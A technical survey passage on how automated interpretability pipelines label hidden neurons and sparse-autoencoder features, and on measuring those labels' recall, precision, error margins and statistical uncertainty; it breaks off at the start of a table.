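# Error and uncertainty in automatically generated labels for hidden neurons

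## How a pipeline labels a hidden unit

Automated interpretability methods describe in words what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. A program runs the network on many inputs, records which inputs make a given part react strongly, and gives that part a short description, such as "crosswalk" or "references to dates". People used to do this by hand, but as OpenAI noted when it released such a tool in 2023, manual inspection does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

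The descriptions can be wrong, which can cause harm. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine a model that reads chest X-rays and bases a pneumonia diagnosis on a neuron described as "lung opacity". If the neuron actually responds to markings specific to one hospital, the description will mislead any clinician who relies on it.

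### Neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

A neural network computes its output in layers. The layers between input and output consist of hidden units, and each unit turns the values it receives into a number, its activation. In a language model, a unit has one activation for every token (a word or piece of a word). In a convolutional image network, a unit produces a grid of activations, one for each region of the picture, and many methods average the grid into a single number. A label is a word, sentence or formula that is meant to describe which inputs activate the unit.

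A single neuron may not correspond to anything people have a word for. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this on a 256-unit layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. They rotated the layer at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer held the same information, but the number of distinct concepts that matched some unit fell by 80%. Individual neurons were therefore better places to look for concepts than random mixtures of neurons.

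Most neurons still do not fit a single description. A unit is polysemantic if it activates in several quite different contexts, and any short label for such a unit must leave something out.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get around this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder turns the activations of one layer into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original activations from the few that are not. Each position in the list is called a feature, and researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing, where a neuron stood for several. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used autoencoders with up to 262,000 features, only a few dozen of which are active on a given token. Their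 labels for features scored significantly higher than their labels for neurons. But features, like neurons, still need to be labelled, and there are far too many for anyone to read through. The term "hidden unit" covers both neurons and features.

### One feature, from text to score

Paulo and colleagues' pipeline follows the usual order of steps. They first ran the language model over 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public text corpus, and stored the activations of every feature. These tokens were their probing dataset, the text or images on which a pipeline records a unit's activations to label the unit or test its label.

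One feature activated on snippets such as "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". A second language model, the explainer, labeled each feature from 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed underneath. It labeled this feature "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", and added that these often indicate a return or a reversal. The label is broader than the three snippets quoted here. It also fits "walked towards the door", but the snippets are not enough to tell whether that phrase activates the feature.

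In the last step, a model called the scorer receives the label and some new text and predicts the activations. For this feature, the new text included "The term 'regression' was". The label gets a high score if the predictions agree with the recorded activations.

The label depends heavily on which snippets the explainer is given. Many pipelines give it only the inputs with the highest activations. Paulo and colleagues compared this with drawing examples from the whole range of activation strengths. For one feature, the top examples led to a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. The wider selection led to a label that also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, which suggests that the feature responds partly to spelling. The scorer sorted 93% of test snippets correctly with the wider label, against 74% with the narrow one. But for a feature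 concerned with food and leftovers, the wider selection led to a vague label about prepositions and articles, and accuracy was 54%, against 89% with the label from the top examples.

### Where the words come from

The oldest of the three main families of methods matches units against concepts that people have already marked in the inputs. Bau and colleagues assembled Broden, a collection of images annotated with objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours, mostly down to the pixel. Their method treats each unit as if it were trying to outline a concept. For every unit it finds the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counted over all positions in all images. It enlarges the grid of activations to the size of the image and keeps the pixels above the threshold. It then compares this mask, M, with the annotators' mask for a concept, L, by intersection over union:

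IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The sums run over the images x, and the IoU lies between 0 (no overlap) and 1 (identical masks). The method repeats the comparison for 1,197 concepts. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the one with the highest IoU becomes the label.

That cut-off is lenient. If the two masks have equal areas, an IoU of 0.04 means that they overlap on less than 8% of each mask. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors in every network but leave the order of the networks the same. This is a good defence of comparisons between networks, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to believe a particular label that barely met the cut-off.

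The vocabulary is also fixed in advance, so a unit that responds to something missing from Broden gets a poor match or none. The method labelled one AlexNet unit "crosswalk", while a person labelled it "horizontal lines". Bau and colleagues asked crowdworkers to check the method's labels. Among units that people had been able to describe themselves, the workers accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first, where Broden's words for colours and textures were often inadequate.

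*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for annotated images. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, which represents images and texts as vectors in a common space so that matching pairs lie close together. The method first computes how well each probing image fits each entry in a concept set, the list of candidate labels (by default, the 20,000 most common English words). It then records the unit's activation on every image. The label is the word whose pattern of fit over the images is most similar to the unit's pattern of activation.

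Oikarinen and Weng found that the choice of similarity measure has a large effect. Cosine similarity did badly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit. The best of the four measures they tried scores a word by how well it fits the strongly activating images, minus a penalty for words that are likely in general. They checked the results on the output layer, where the correct label for each neuron is the name of its class. On a network that classifies scenes, their method found the exact name for 58% of the neurons and Network Dissection found it for 44%, with the same images and concept set for both. Hidden units have no known correct labels to check against. The basic procedure also returns a word for every unit, even when the best match is poor, and it uses CLIP instead of annotators to determine what an image shows.

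Both of these methods choose labels from a list. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) instead had a language model write free-form labels. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the set-up in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes. Bills and colleagues ran the network under study, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, on 50,000 texts and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation and then, in a second role, used it to predict the neuron's activations on other text.

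OpenAI published labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and the vast majority scored poorly. Among the limits of the method, OpenAI lists polysemantic neurons and neurons that represent something people have no word for. It can also be unclear what a free-text label claims. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) takes a label to mean that the neuron activates on all inputs of the described kind and on no others. By that standard, even GPT-4's most confident labels had high error rates. A neuron can fail to activate on inputs that fit its label, and it can activate on inputs that don't. A label's error margin is based on the share of inputs not fitting the label that still activate the neuron.

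### Four ways to grade a label

Four scores are commonly used for language models, and van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) ran all of them side by side in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*.

**Simulation** is the scoring method used by Bills and colleagues. The scorer reads the label and a text and predicts how strongly the unit activates on each token, for instance on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual activations, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 expected by chance.

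**Detection** requires less of the scorer, which reads whole sequences and predicts whether each one activates the unit. Van der Ben and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the scorer rates a random activating sequence above a random non-activating one, with ties counted as half. It runs from 0 to 1, with chance at 0.5. Detection tests differ between papers. Van der Ben and colleagues used the ten sequences with the highest activations and ten random ones, while Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each kind, sampled the activating ones evenly from weak to strong, and reported accuracy.

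**Fuzzing** applies the yes-or-no question to tokens. The scorer sees sequences in which some tokens are marked, and judges whether the label describes the marked tokens. In some sequences, the wrong tokens are marked. The score again ranges from 0 to 1.

These three scores can differ for the same label. Paulo and colleagues give an example that begins "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters". It scored 0.97 on fuzzing, because it is easy to tell marked links from marked ordinary words, but 0.19 on simulation, which requires the scorer to know which part of the link activates the feature. Another label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection because it described the right tokens but was too vague about the sentences around them.

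**Purity** comes from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, and it works in the opposite direction. A language model rates natural text sequences for how clearly they express the labelled concept: 0 for absent, 1 for partial, 2 for clear. After discarding the partial cases, one ranks the remaining sequences by the unit's activation and computes the average precision:

AP = Σⱼ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) · pⱼ

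For each threshold j on the activation, pⱼ is the share of sequences above the threshold that express the concept, and rⱼ is the share of all concept sequences that lie above it. If two of four sequences express the concept and they rank first and third, precision is 1 at the first and 2/3 at the third. Recall rises by one half each time, so the average precision (AP) is ½ · 1 + ½ · ⅔ ≈ 0.83. A value near 1 means that strong activations are specific to the concept. A low value means that unrelated sequences also activate the unit strongly, as would happen if a polysemantic unit had a label for only one of its meanings. One unit that Puri and colleagues examined reacted strongly to the word "each" and also to many unrelated words, which lowered its purity.

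### Labelling as a search

Yan and colleagues put most of this into one formula. A unit is a function f(x) that gives an activation for each input x. A label is a function c(x) that gives the probability, between 0 and 1, that x shows the concept. With a concept set C and a probing dataset D, the pipeline returns

ĉ = argmax over c in C of sim(f, c; D)

that is, the candidate whose estimated similarity to the unit is highest. If both functions take only the values 0 and 1, the similarity could be plain accuracy, the share of inputs in D on which f and c agree. Network Dissection uses IoU, with annotators supplying c. CLIP-Dissect uses its own measure and lets CLIP supply c. Yan and colleagues call this the inverse of machine learning: training holds the concept fixed and searches for a function that matches it, whereas labelling holds the function fixed and searches for a concept. The formula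 applies equally to sparse-autoencoder features.

Free-text labelling only loosely fits this scheme of choosing the best candidate. GPT-4 proposes a label and the scorer then estimates its similarity, without comparing every sentence GPT-4 could write. In all cases the similarity is estimated from D, so the label that scores best on D may not be the best for all the inputs the network might receive. Even the best candidate in C may be a bad label.

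Someone has to choose the inputs, the activation threshold, the annotators or a model to replace them, the explainer and its prompt, and the scorer. These choices raise three separate questions about any label.

- Is the label wrong? Agreement between reruns does not settle this. A pipeline could write "lung opacity" every time for the neuron that responds to hospital markings. With free text it can even be unclear what would count as wrong, and Atkinson and Feucht quote a suggestion to use a rigorously interpreted formalism instead, such as a programming language; labels derived by logic from an ontology, a structured vocabulary of concepts, are one attempt at this.
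- Would a rerun give another label? The buffer feature got a different one when only the selection of examples changed.
- Would a rerun give another score? The score can move while the wording stays the same, since the scorer may meet other test sequences. In the experiments of van der Ben and colleagues the choice of corpus, examples, explainer and phrasing together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of sparse autoencoder did.

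## False positives, misses and the error margin of a label

If a unit is labeled "crosswalk", a picture of a crosswalk that does not activate the unit is a miss, and a picture without a crosswalk that activates it is a false positive. To count both kinds of error, researchers need inputs with and without the concept, and a threshold above which they treat the unit as active. Each input then belongs in one of four cells, depending on whether the concept is present and whether the unit is active.

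*Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026) works through an example with 7,203 test images, 4,000 of which show a particular visual property. The detector is a rule about two neurons, and it holds when both of their values are at or below set limits. If a rule that holds is treated like a unit that activates, the counts are:

| | Active | Not active |
|---|---|---|
| Property present | 2,900 (hits) | 1,100 (misses) |
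| Property absent | 31 (false positives) | 3,172 |

Three ratios follow from the table.

- **Label recall** is the share of inputs showing the concept that activate the unit: 2,900 / 4,000 = 72.5%.
- **Label precision** is the share of activating inputs that show the concept: 2,900 / 2,931 ≈ 98.9%.
- The **error margin** is the share of inputs without the concept that still activate the unit: 31 / 3,203 ≈ 1.0%. Statisticians call this the false-positive rate.

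Recall and the error margin each use a single row of the table. Precision uses a column, which combines both rows, so it depends on the share of test inputs that show the concept. In this example, more than half do. If only 40 images in the test set had shown the concept instead of 4,000, the rule would have found about 29 of them, with the same 31 false positives. Precision would have dropped to 48% even though the neurons were the same.

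Papers differ in which ratio they call precision and which they call recall. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* treats the label as a prediction and the neuron's activation as the truth, so its "precision" is label recall as defined here, and its "recall" is label precision. All figures below use the definitions above.

Filling in the table also requires knowing which inputs really show the concept. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this difficulty by using artificial data built from 16,384 known features, so it can compute precision and recall for each autoencoder feature against the true feature it matches best. For real networks, researchers have to rely on annotators, search engines or language models, all of which make mistakes.

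### What the strongest examples leave out

Most labels come from the inputs that activate a unit most. If those inputs all show crosswalks, a very high activation probably indicates a crosswalk. But a label's precision depends on every input that activates the unit. Suppose a neuron activates on 5,000 out of 50,000 texts and the explainer is given only the top 20. Those 20 are the least typical 0.4% of the activating texts, and the other 4,980 could be about anything. The sample also includes no texts that fit the label but leave the neuron inactive, so it provides no information about misses.

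Adding inputs with low activations only partly solves this. Concept Induction, a method that uses logic to derive labels from an ontology, contrasts images that activate a neuron with images that hardly activate it. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) used images with at least 80% of the neuron's maximum activation as positive examples and images with at most 20% as negative ones. The images in between did not influence the label, even though they activate the neuron. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) uses the same cut-offs and also drops every image with an activation of zero.

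The test that followed in the 2024 work measured only recall. The researchers searched Google Images for each label and counted the label as confirmed if at least 80% of the resulting images activated the neuron, regardless of how often other images also activated it. Neuron 1, labeled "cross walk", activated on 165 of 186 crosswalk images (88.7%), so its label passed. It also activated on 28.9% of the images found with other labels. Some of these showed other parts of roads, and several showed bushes or plants. "Bushes, bush" was the third-ranked label for this neuron, and 48% of the images found with that phrase activated it.

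*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) still uses the 80% rule. It also reports a "non-target" figure, defined as the share of the concept's own images that activate a different neuron. This figure shows whether other neurons also respond to crosswalks, but not how often the "cross walk" neuron activates on images without a crosswalk.

### Measuring the error margin

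Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, set out to measure these false positives. They used the same network, a ResNet50V2 that sorts photographs from the ADE20K collection into ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms, highways and skyscrapers. Its last hidden layer has 64 neurons. They considered the three top-ranked labels for each neuron.

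For every label they computed two percentages on Google images: how many images found with the label activate the neuron, and how many images found with other labels do. They repeated the count at four thresholds: any activation above 0, and activations above 20%, 40% and 60% of the highest value recorded for that neuron. They then kept the labels with a recall above 80%. Some of their rows, in per cent, are:

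| Label | Neurons | Recall (above 0) | Margin above 0 | Margin above 20% | Margin above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open fireplace and coffee table | 41 | 88.5 | 16.4 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| cross walk | 1 | 88.8 | 28.2 | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| buffet | 62 | 83.6 | 32.7 | 12.4 | 0.8 |
| mountain | 43 | 99.4 | 88.5 | 64.2 | 4.3 |
| skyscraper | 22 | 99.4 | 54.9 | 21.9 | 1.0 |
| skyscraper | 54 | 98.7 | 70.4 | 26.9 | 0.9 |
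| skyscraper | 63 | 94.4 | 51.6 | 20.6 | 1.1 |
| skyscraper | 22, 63 | 96.9 | 36.4 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| skyscraper | 22, 54, 63 | 95.4 | 29.1 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| skyscraper | 22, 26, 54, 63 | 80.6 | 13.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

A neuron can have high recall for a label without being specific to it. Neuron 43, for example, activates on 99.4% of mountain images, so the label "mountain" easily passes the 80% test, but the neuron also activates on 88.5% of the images found with other labels. The label "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a highway) also passes for this neuron, with a recall of 95.5% and a margin of 85.0%. The simplest explanation is that neuron 43 activates on nearly every picture in the test.

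A higher threshold removes most of the false positives. Neuron 43 activates above 60% of its maximum on only 4.3% of the images without mountains. It must also miss more mountains at that threshold, but the published tables give recall only for activations above 0, so how many more is unknown.

Some of the counted false positives may be correct detections, because a picture that Google returns for "road" may well include a crosswalk. In that case, the true error margin for "cross walk" would be lower than the reported one.

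### Requiring several neurons at once

Dalal and colleagues did not expect single neurons to be precise. If a network spreads information over many neurons, each will react to many things, and only the combination will identify a concept. They therefore also examined how often several neurons activate together. Sixty-four neurons can form 2⁶⁴ groups, too many to test, so they tested only groups of neurons with related labels.

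Requiring several neurons to activate together lowers the error margin, as the skyscraper rows show. Neurons 22, 54 and 63 each activate on more than half of the images without skyscrapers. All three activate together on 29.1% of those images, and requiring neuron 26 as well lowers the margin to 13.1%. If only activations above 20% of the maximum count, the margin for all four neurons is below 1%. Other labels also improve. Neurons 3 and 50, both labelled "pillow", have margins of 61.3% and 66.8% separately and 46.5% together.

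Some of this drop is automatic, since a condition with more parts holds less often. If the false positives of neurons 22, 54 and 63 were independent, all three would activate together on 0.549 × 0.704 × 0.516 ≈ 20% of the wrong images. The actual figure is 29.1%, so the neurons tend to react to the same wrong images, and adding more of them helps less than it would if their false positives were independent. Recall also drops, from 95.4% with three neurons to 80.6% with four. One more neuron with a similar effect would have pushed the group below the 80% limit.

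### Why a margin of 12.4% does not mean 12.4% of detections are wrong

When neuron 62, the "buffet" neuron, activates above 20% of its maximum on a new picture, the picture may still show no buffet. According to Dalal and colleagues, this happens in at most about 12.4% of such cases, if the error margin holds up.

The error margin of the label "buffet" is the probability that the neuron activates when there is no buffet, P(active | no buffet). A user who sees the neuron activate needs a different probability, that there is no buffet given that the neuron is active, P(no buffet | active). To calculate it, they must also know how common buffets are.

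If ten of 1,000 pictures show a buffet and any activation above 0 counts, the neuron activates on about eight of the ten, because its recall is 83.6%. The error margin is 32.7%, so it also activates on about 324 of the other 990 pictures. About 2.5% of these 332 activations are correct. If 100 of the 1,000 pictures show a buffet, the neuron activates on about 84 pictures with a buffet and 294 without, and about 22% of its activations are correct.

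Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Write r for label recall, m for the error margin and b for the base rate, which is the share of all inputs that show the concept. Then label precision is

P(concept | active) = r·b / (r·b + m·(1 − b))

One can use it to work out when the 12.4% reading would be true. The share of wrong detections is one minus this precision. Requiring that share to be no larger than m gives

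b ≥ (1 − m) / (1 − m + r)

At the 20% threshold, m is 0.124. The tables do not give the recall at that threshold, but it cannot exceed the 83.6% measured above 0, because every activation above 20% of the maximum is also above 0. With r = 0.836, the formula gives b ≥ 0.51, and even with perfect recall b would have to be at least 0.47. So the reading holds only if about half of all the pictures the network receives show a buffet. If one picture in ten shows a buffet, at most 43% of the activations above 20% are correct, and if one in a hundred does, at most 6% are.

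The ratio r/m makes neurons easier to compare because it is the factor by which an activation multiplies the odds that the concept is present, whatever the base rate. It is 2.6 for "buffet" above 0 and 5.4 for "open fireplace and coffee table". For "mountain" it is only 1.1, so an activation of neuron 43 is hardly any evidence of a mountain. The group of four skyscraper neurons reaches 6.2, against 1.8 for neuron 22 alone. If 10% of pictures show a skyscraper, precision rises from about 17% with neuron 22 to about 41% with the group, so most detections are still wrong.

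The margins are still useful. A margin is a property of the neuron and of the kind of images that lack the concept, and anyone who knows the base rate in their own application can convert it into a precision. But Dalal and colleagues wanted a number to show users next to the label, and for that purpose the margin alone is badly misleading whenever the concept is rare.

### Testing the margins on other photographs

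The margins came from Google images, so Dalal and colleagues checked them on 1,050 randomly chosen ADE20K images. ADE20K already lists the objects in each image, but they found the lists too incomplete, so they paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to tick every concept that applied. The images were split into 35 batches of 30, with five workers per batch. The network was trained on ADE20K, so these images differ from the Google set but are of a kind similar to its training data.

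Testing 33 concepts at four thresholds gave 132 hypotheses. Each was tested with a Mann-Whitney U test, which compares two samples by the ranks of their values. The alternative hypothesis was that false positives are more common among the Google images than among the ADE20K images, which would make the Google margin a safe upper estimate. A concept counted as confirmed if the p-value was below 0.05. At the threshold of 0, 13 of the 33 concepts were confirmed, and at the three higher thresholds 15, 21 and 23 were.

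From these results they conclude that the Google margins hold on ADE20K or even improve. Their full tables support this at the two lower thresholds but not at the higher ones:

| Threshold | Confirmed, of 33 | Confirmed although the ADE20K rate was higher | ADE20K rate no higher than the margin, of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0 | 13 | 0 | 28 |
| above 20% | 15 | 2 | 28 |
| above 40% | 21 | 8 | 18 |
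| above 60% | 23 | 11 | 15 |

As the threshold rises, more concepts are confirmed but fewer margins hold. Of the 72 confirmed rows, 21 have a higher false-positive rate on ADE20K than on Google. For example, "cross walk" counts as confirmed above 40%, though its rate rose from 1.5% on Google to 9.8% on ADE20K. This may be because the Mann-Whitney test uses ranks rather than the share of images above a threshold. The share is the relevant measure for anyone who wants to rely on the margin as an upper limit.

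The changes vary greatly in size. Above 0, many rates fell steeply. For example, "building and dome" fell from 78.2% to 26.2%, and the four-neuron skyscraper group fell from 13.1% to 3.0%. Above 60%, the rates are so low that even the largest increases are little more than two percentage points. The increases above 20% are more worrying, with the cross-walk rate rising from 6.8% to 16.4% and the buffet rate from 12.4% to 25.8%. Dalal and colleagues use "buffet" as their example to explain what a margin means, but it was not confirmed at any of the four thresholds.

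The ADE20K percentages for "buffet" match whole numbers of images out of 887. If that was the number of images without a buffet, the workers had ticked "buffet" on the other 163 of the 1,050 images, or about 16%. Assuming that recall stayed at 83.6%, and using the ADE20K false-positive rate of 40.1% for activations above 0, about 28% of the buffet neuron's activations would be correct by Bayes' rule. Most of its activations would therefore be wrong even in a sample where buffets seem fairly common. The label's ambiguity may be part of the problem, since "buffet" can mean a table of food or a sideboard.

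Dalal and colleagues ran 132 tests without correcting for their number, which weakens the conclusion. At a significance level of 0.05, chance alone would produce about seven significant results. But they found 72, and 58 of these would remain significant even under the strict Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for most of the confirmed rows.

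The joint tests have a more serious problem because they include only rows that Dalal and colleagues had already confirmed with a test for a difference in the same direction. To see whether the rates fell overall, they applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a test for paired values, to these rows at each threshold and then at all thresholds together. Because of the selection, the joint p-value of about 0.0000006 can't count as independent support. Even with this selection, the test above 60% gave p = 0.058 in the full table, but the short version of the table lists it as below 0.05.

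### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL

The same questions apply to language models. Soon after OpenAI published GPT-4's labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested those labels in two ways. The labels and the network are now old, but the study's design still covers more than most later tests.

The observational test counted misses and false positives. The researchers drew 300 labels at random from the about 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8. To find misses, they used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit a label and write a sentence around each one. To find false positives, they searched a large corpus for text that activates the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the activating words fit the label. They then checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the invalid and ambiguous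 ones.

Average label recall was 0.64 and average label precision was 0.50. These labels were among the best by GPT-4's own measure, yet the neurons didn't activate on about a third of the inputs their labels described, and half of the inputs that did activate them didn't fit the labels. Labels assigned to random neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's labels clearly captured something about their neurons. But the simulation score didn't show which labels were better. Its correlation with the combined measure of recall and precision was −0.1, partly because a score computed on a handful of ordinary texts can fail to reflect either kind of error.

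Precision also depends on the base rate of sentences that fit the label. The paper's formula defines precision as the share of activating test sentences that fit the label, and GPT-3.5 wrote some of the test sentences to fit it. Precision could be lower than 0.50 in ordinary text, where such sentences are rarer.

Errors can show how a label should be corrected. One neuron labeled "days of the week" failed to activate on days that did not follow the word "on", but activated on "Google" and "Facebook" when they did, so a better label would have mentioned the preposition. Another neuron had the label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When the researchers replaced each adjective in the test sentences with its opposite, so that a "minor" turning point became a "major" one, the neuron activated about as strongly as before. They read 100 labels with false positives and found at least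 six where the neuron also activated on opposites. In most cases, though, the false positives had no visible connection to the label but formed a coherent concept of their own, as expected of a polysemantic neuron.

They also tried combining neurons, as Dalal and colleagues later did with images. For each label, they took the neurons with the most similar labels and trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of their activations, to predict whether a text fits the label. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with 16. But 16 neurons chosen at random reached 0.69, so most of the group's performance did not depend on the labels. The skyscraper experiment has no such control, so it is hard to tell how much of its improvement any group of active neurons would have provided.

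### Whether the network uses the labelled concept

The second test in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* went beyond recall and precision by changing the neurons' activations and examining the network's output. This test was needed because a neuron can activate on exactly the right inputs and still play no part in what the network does with them.

Suppose a neuron has the label "years". The network receives "The year after 2023 is" and should continue with 2024. In a separate run it receives "The year after 2000 is". The researchers copy the neuron's activation from the second run into the first. If the neuron really carries the year, the network should now continue the first text with 2001. In symbols, with b for the first input, s for the second and z for the copied activation, the test asks whether

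τ(M with a set to z, run on b) = τ(M run on s)

where M is the network, a is the neuron and τ reads off the relevant part of the output. The share of input pairs for which this holds is the interchange intervention accuracy.

One experiment used two tasks for each of several common concepts, including numbers, verbs, places and names of people. In one task GPT-2 XL had to complete "The capital of Canada is", and in another it had to convert miles to kilometres. GPT-2 XL could solve every task, and each task had 256 input pairs. Because single neurons rarely have much effect, the experiment replaced the activations of whole groups. It compared the top few per cent of neurons, ranked by the score of their GPT-4 label, with neurons chosen at random and neurons chosen by how closely their activations followed the words in question.

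Neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Only the labels for numbers did better than chance, and they still did far worse than choosing neurons by their activations. The method of swapping activations does not explain this failure, because in the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the total effect. That 20% is still hundreds of neurons, and changing a single neuron did not change the output as predicted in any task tested.

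This result concerns whether the labels help to locate a concept to edit or remove. A label with high recall and precision may still be useful for identifying what is in the input, which is the purpose Dalal and colleagues had in mind. But someone who plans to change a network's behaviour through its labelled neurons needs a test of this kind, because recall and precision don't measure whether the labels help with that.

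### Features that miss inputs like their own examples

Sparse autoencoder features fit a single description more often than neurons do, but their labels can still be too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that activates on "Tom" only when it follows "Hello". If "Tom" appears only after "Hello" in the dataset, the explainer will probably write a label about "Tom" and leave out the condition. The label will then get a perfect score when tested on the same dataset. In new text, the feature will not activate on most occurrences of "Tom", so label recall is low.

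The paper informally checks how often labels are too broad. Language models turned the labels of some features into regular expressions, which are search patterns that a computer can apply exactly, and the researchers compared the matches with the features' activations. About half of the labels were nearly perfect, with an F1 score of 99.5 or more. The rest were too broad to varying degrees. The check depends on how faithfully a search pattern can express the label, so it suits labels about particular words better than labels about topics.

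A miss of this kind may occur because the label is too broad or because the feature responds to only an arbitrary part of a perfectly good concept. To separate these causes, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using their labels. For each feature, they collected the ten snippets that activate it most strongly and five more sampled in proportion to activation strength. They then had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar texts based on these snippets. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. This amounts to the recall of an ideal label, one that describes the examples exactly and nothing more. When they added automatically generated labels to the prompt, the new texts activated the features less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

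They applied the method to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Most features activated reliably on the new texts. But among the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the texts, and 23 (just under 2%) on a fifth or fewer. A high score therefore usually goes with reliable activation but doesn't guarantee it. Someone using a "harmful requests" feature as an alarm would want to know whether it is one of the exceptions.

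To check whether the new texts were simply bad imitations, Tian and colleagues had people compare 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with the feature's real examples, without telling them which texts were generated. The judges, who included at least one of the researchers, rated 79% of these texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of snippets that did activate the feature. They rated only one of the 62 "unrelated". Eight features with high interpretability scores activated on none of their new texts. For three of these features, the texts may have failed because they gave no context before the word that should have activated the feature.

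Average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, at between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million features, compared with between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with 65,000. The difference could come partly from a known effect of training, which rewards an autoencoder for keeping few features active. If an autoencoder has both a feature for mathematics and a narrower one for algebra, the mathematics feature may stop activating on algebra, and the label "mathematics" would then cover text that the feature misses.

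The averages probably overstate the sensitivity of the features as a whole. Tian and colleagues left out features that activated too rarely to provide 15 snippets, and features that often failed to activate on their own snippets after these were cut to about 20 tokens. The second group probably includes many features that depend on longer contexts. Together, the two rules removed about half of the features in the 65,000-feature autoencoders and 79% of those in the largest ones. Sensitivity also measures only misses, so a feature that activated on every text in the corpus would get a perfect score.

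## Uncertainty from the choice of inputs

The label that scores best on a probing dataset may do so by chance. Suppose a neuron activates on 60% of all buses and 50% of all trucks, and a method picks the label with the higher recall. "Bus" is the better label, but if the probing dataset has only ten images of each, more trucks than buses will activate the neuron about 25% of the time, and the method will choose "truck". With 1,000 images of each, this almost never happens. A longer list of candidates increases the risk because each extra candidate could be a poor label that scores well by luck.

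### A bound for every candidate at once

Write sim(f, c) for the similarity between a unit f and a label c over all the inputs the network might receive, and ŝim(f, c) for the estimate from the probing dataset. For a single label, let r(δ) be a margin that the error of the estimate exceeds with probability at most δ. Yan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|ŝim(f, c) − sim(f, c)| ≤ r(δ/|C|) for every c in C

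where |C| is the number of candidates in the concept set.

For any one candidate, the error exceeds r(δ/|C|) with probability at most δ/|C|. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). The probability that at least one of the |C| errors exceeds r(δ/|C|) is therefore at most |C| · δ/|C| = δ. The union bound doesn't require the errors to be independent, which matters here because all the candidates share the same inputs. The Bonferroni correction for multiple tests uses the same rule.

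A limit on the loss from choosing the wrong label follows. Let ĉ be the chosen label and c* the best one in C. If the bound holds, then

sim(f, ĉ) ≥ ŝim(f, ĉ) − r ≥ ŝim(f, c*) − r ≥ sim(f, c*) − 2r

The middle step holds because ĉ had the highest estimate. The chosen label is therefore at most 2r worse than the best one.

### How large r is

For the five similarity measures that Yan and colleagues analyse, r has the same form,

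r(δ) = √( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

and only the effective sample size m differs. For accuracy, every input counts, and the formula is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value. Label precision is an accuracy computed only on the inputs that activate the unit, so only those count. Label recall uses only the inputs that show the concept, and IoU uses those that do either or both. AUROC is the AUC used for detection, here for how well the unit's activation separates inputs with the concept from those without. Its m depends on ρ, the share of inputs that show the concept.

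For example, with 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, δ/|C| is 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, and ln(2/0.00005) is about 10.6. The example uses 10,000 inputs, of which 500 activate the unit and 10 show the concept.

| Measure | Effective sample size m | m in the example | r |
|---|---|---|---|
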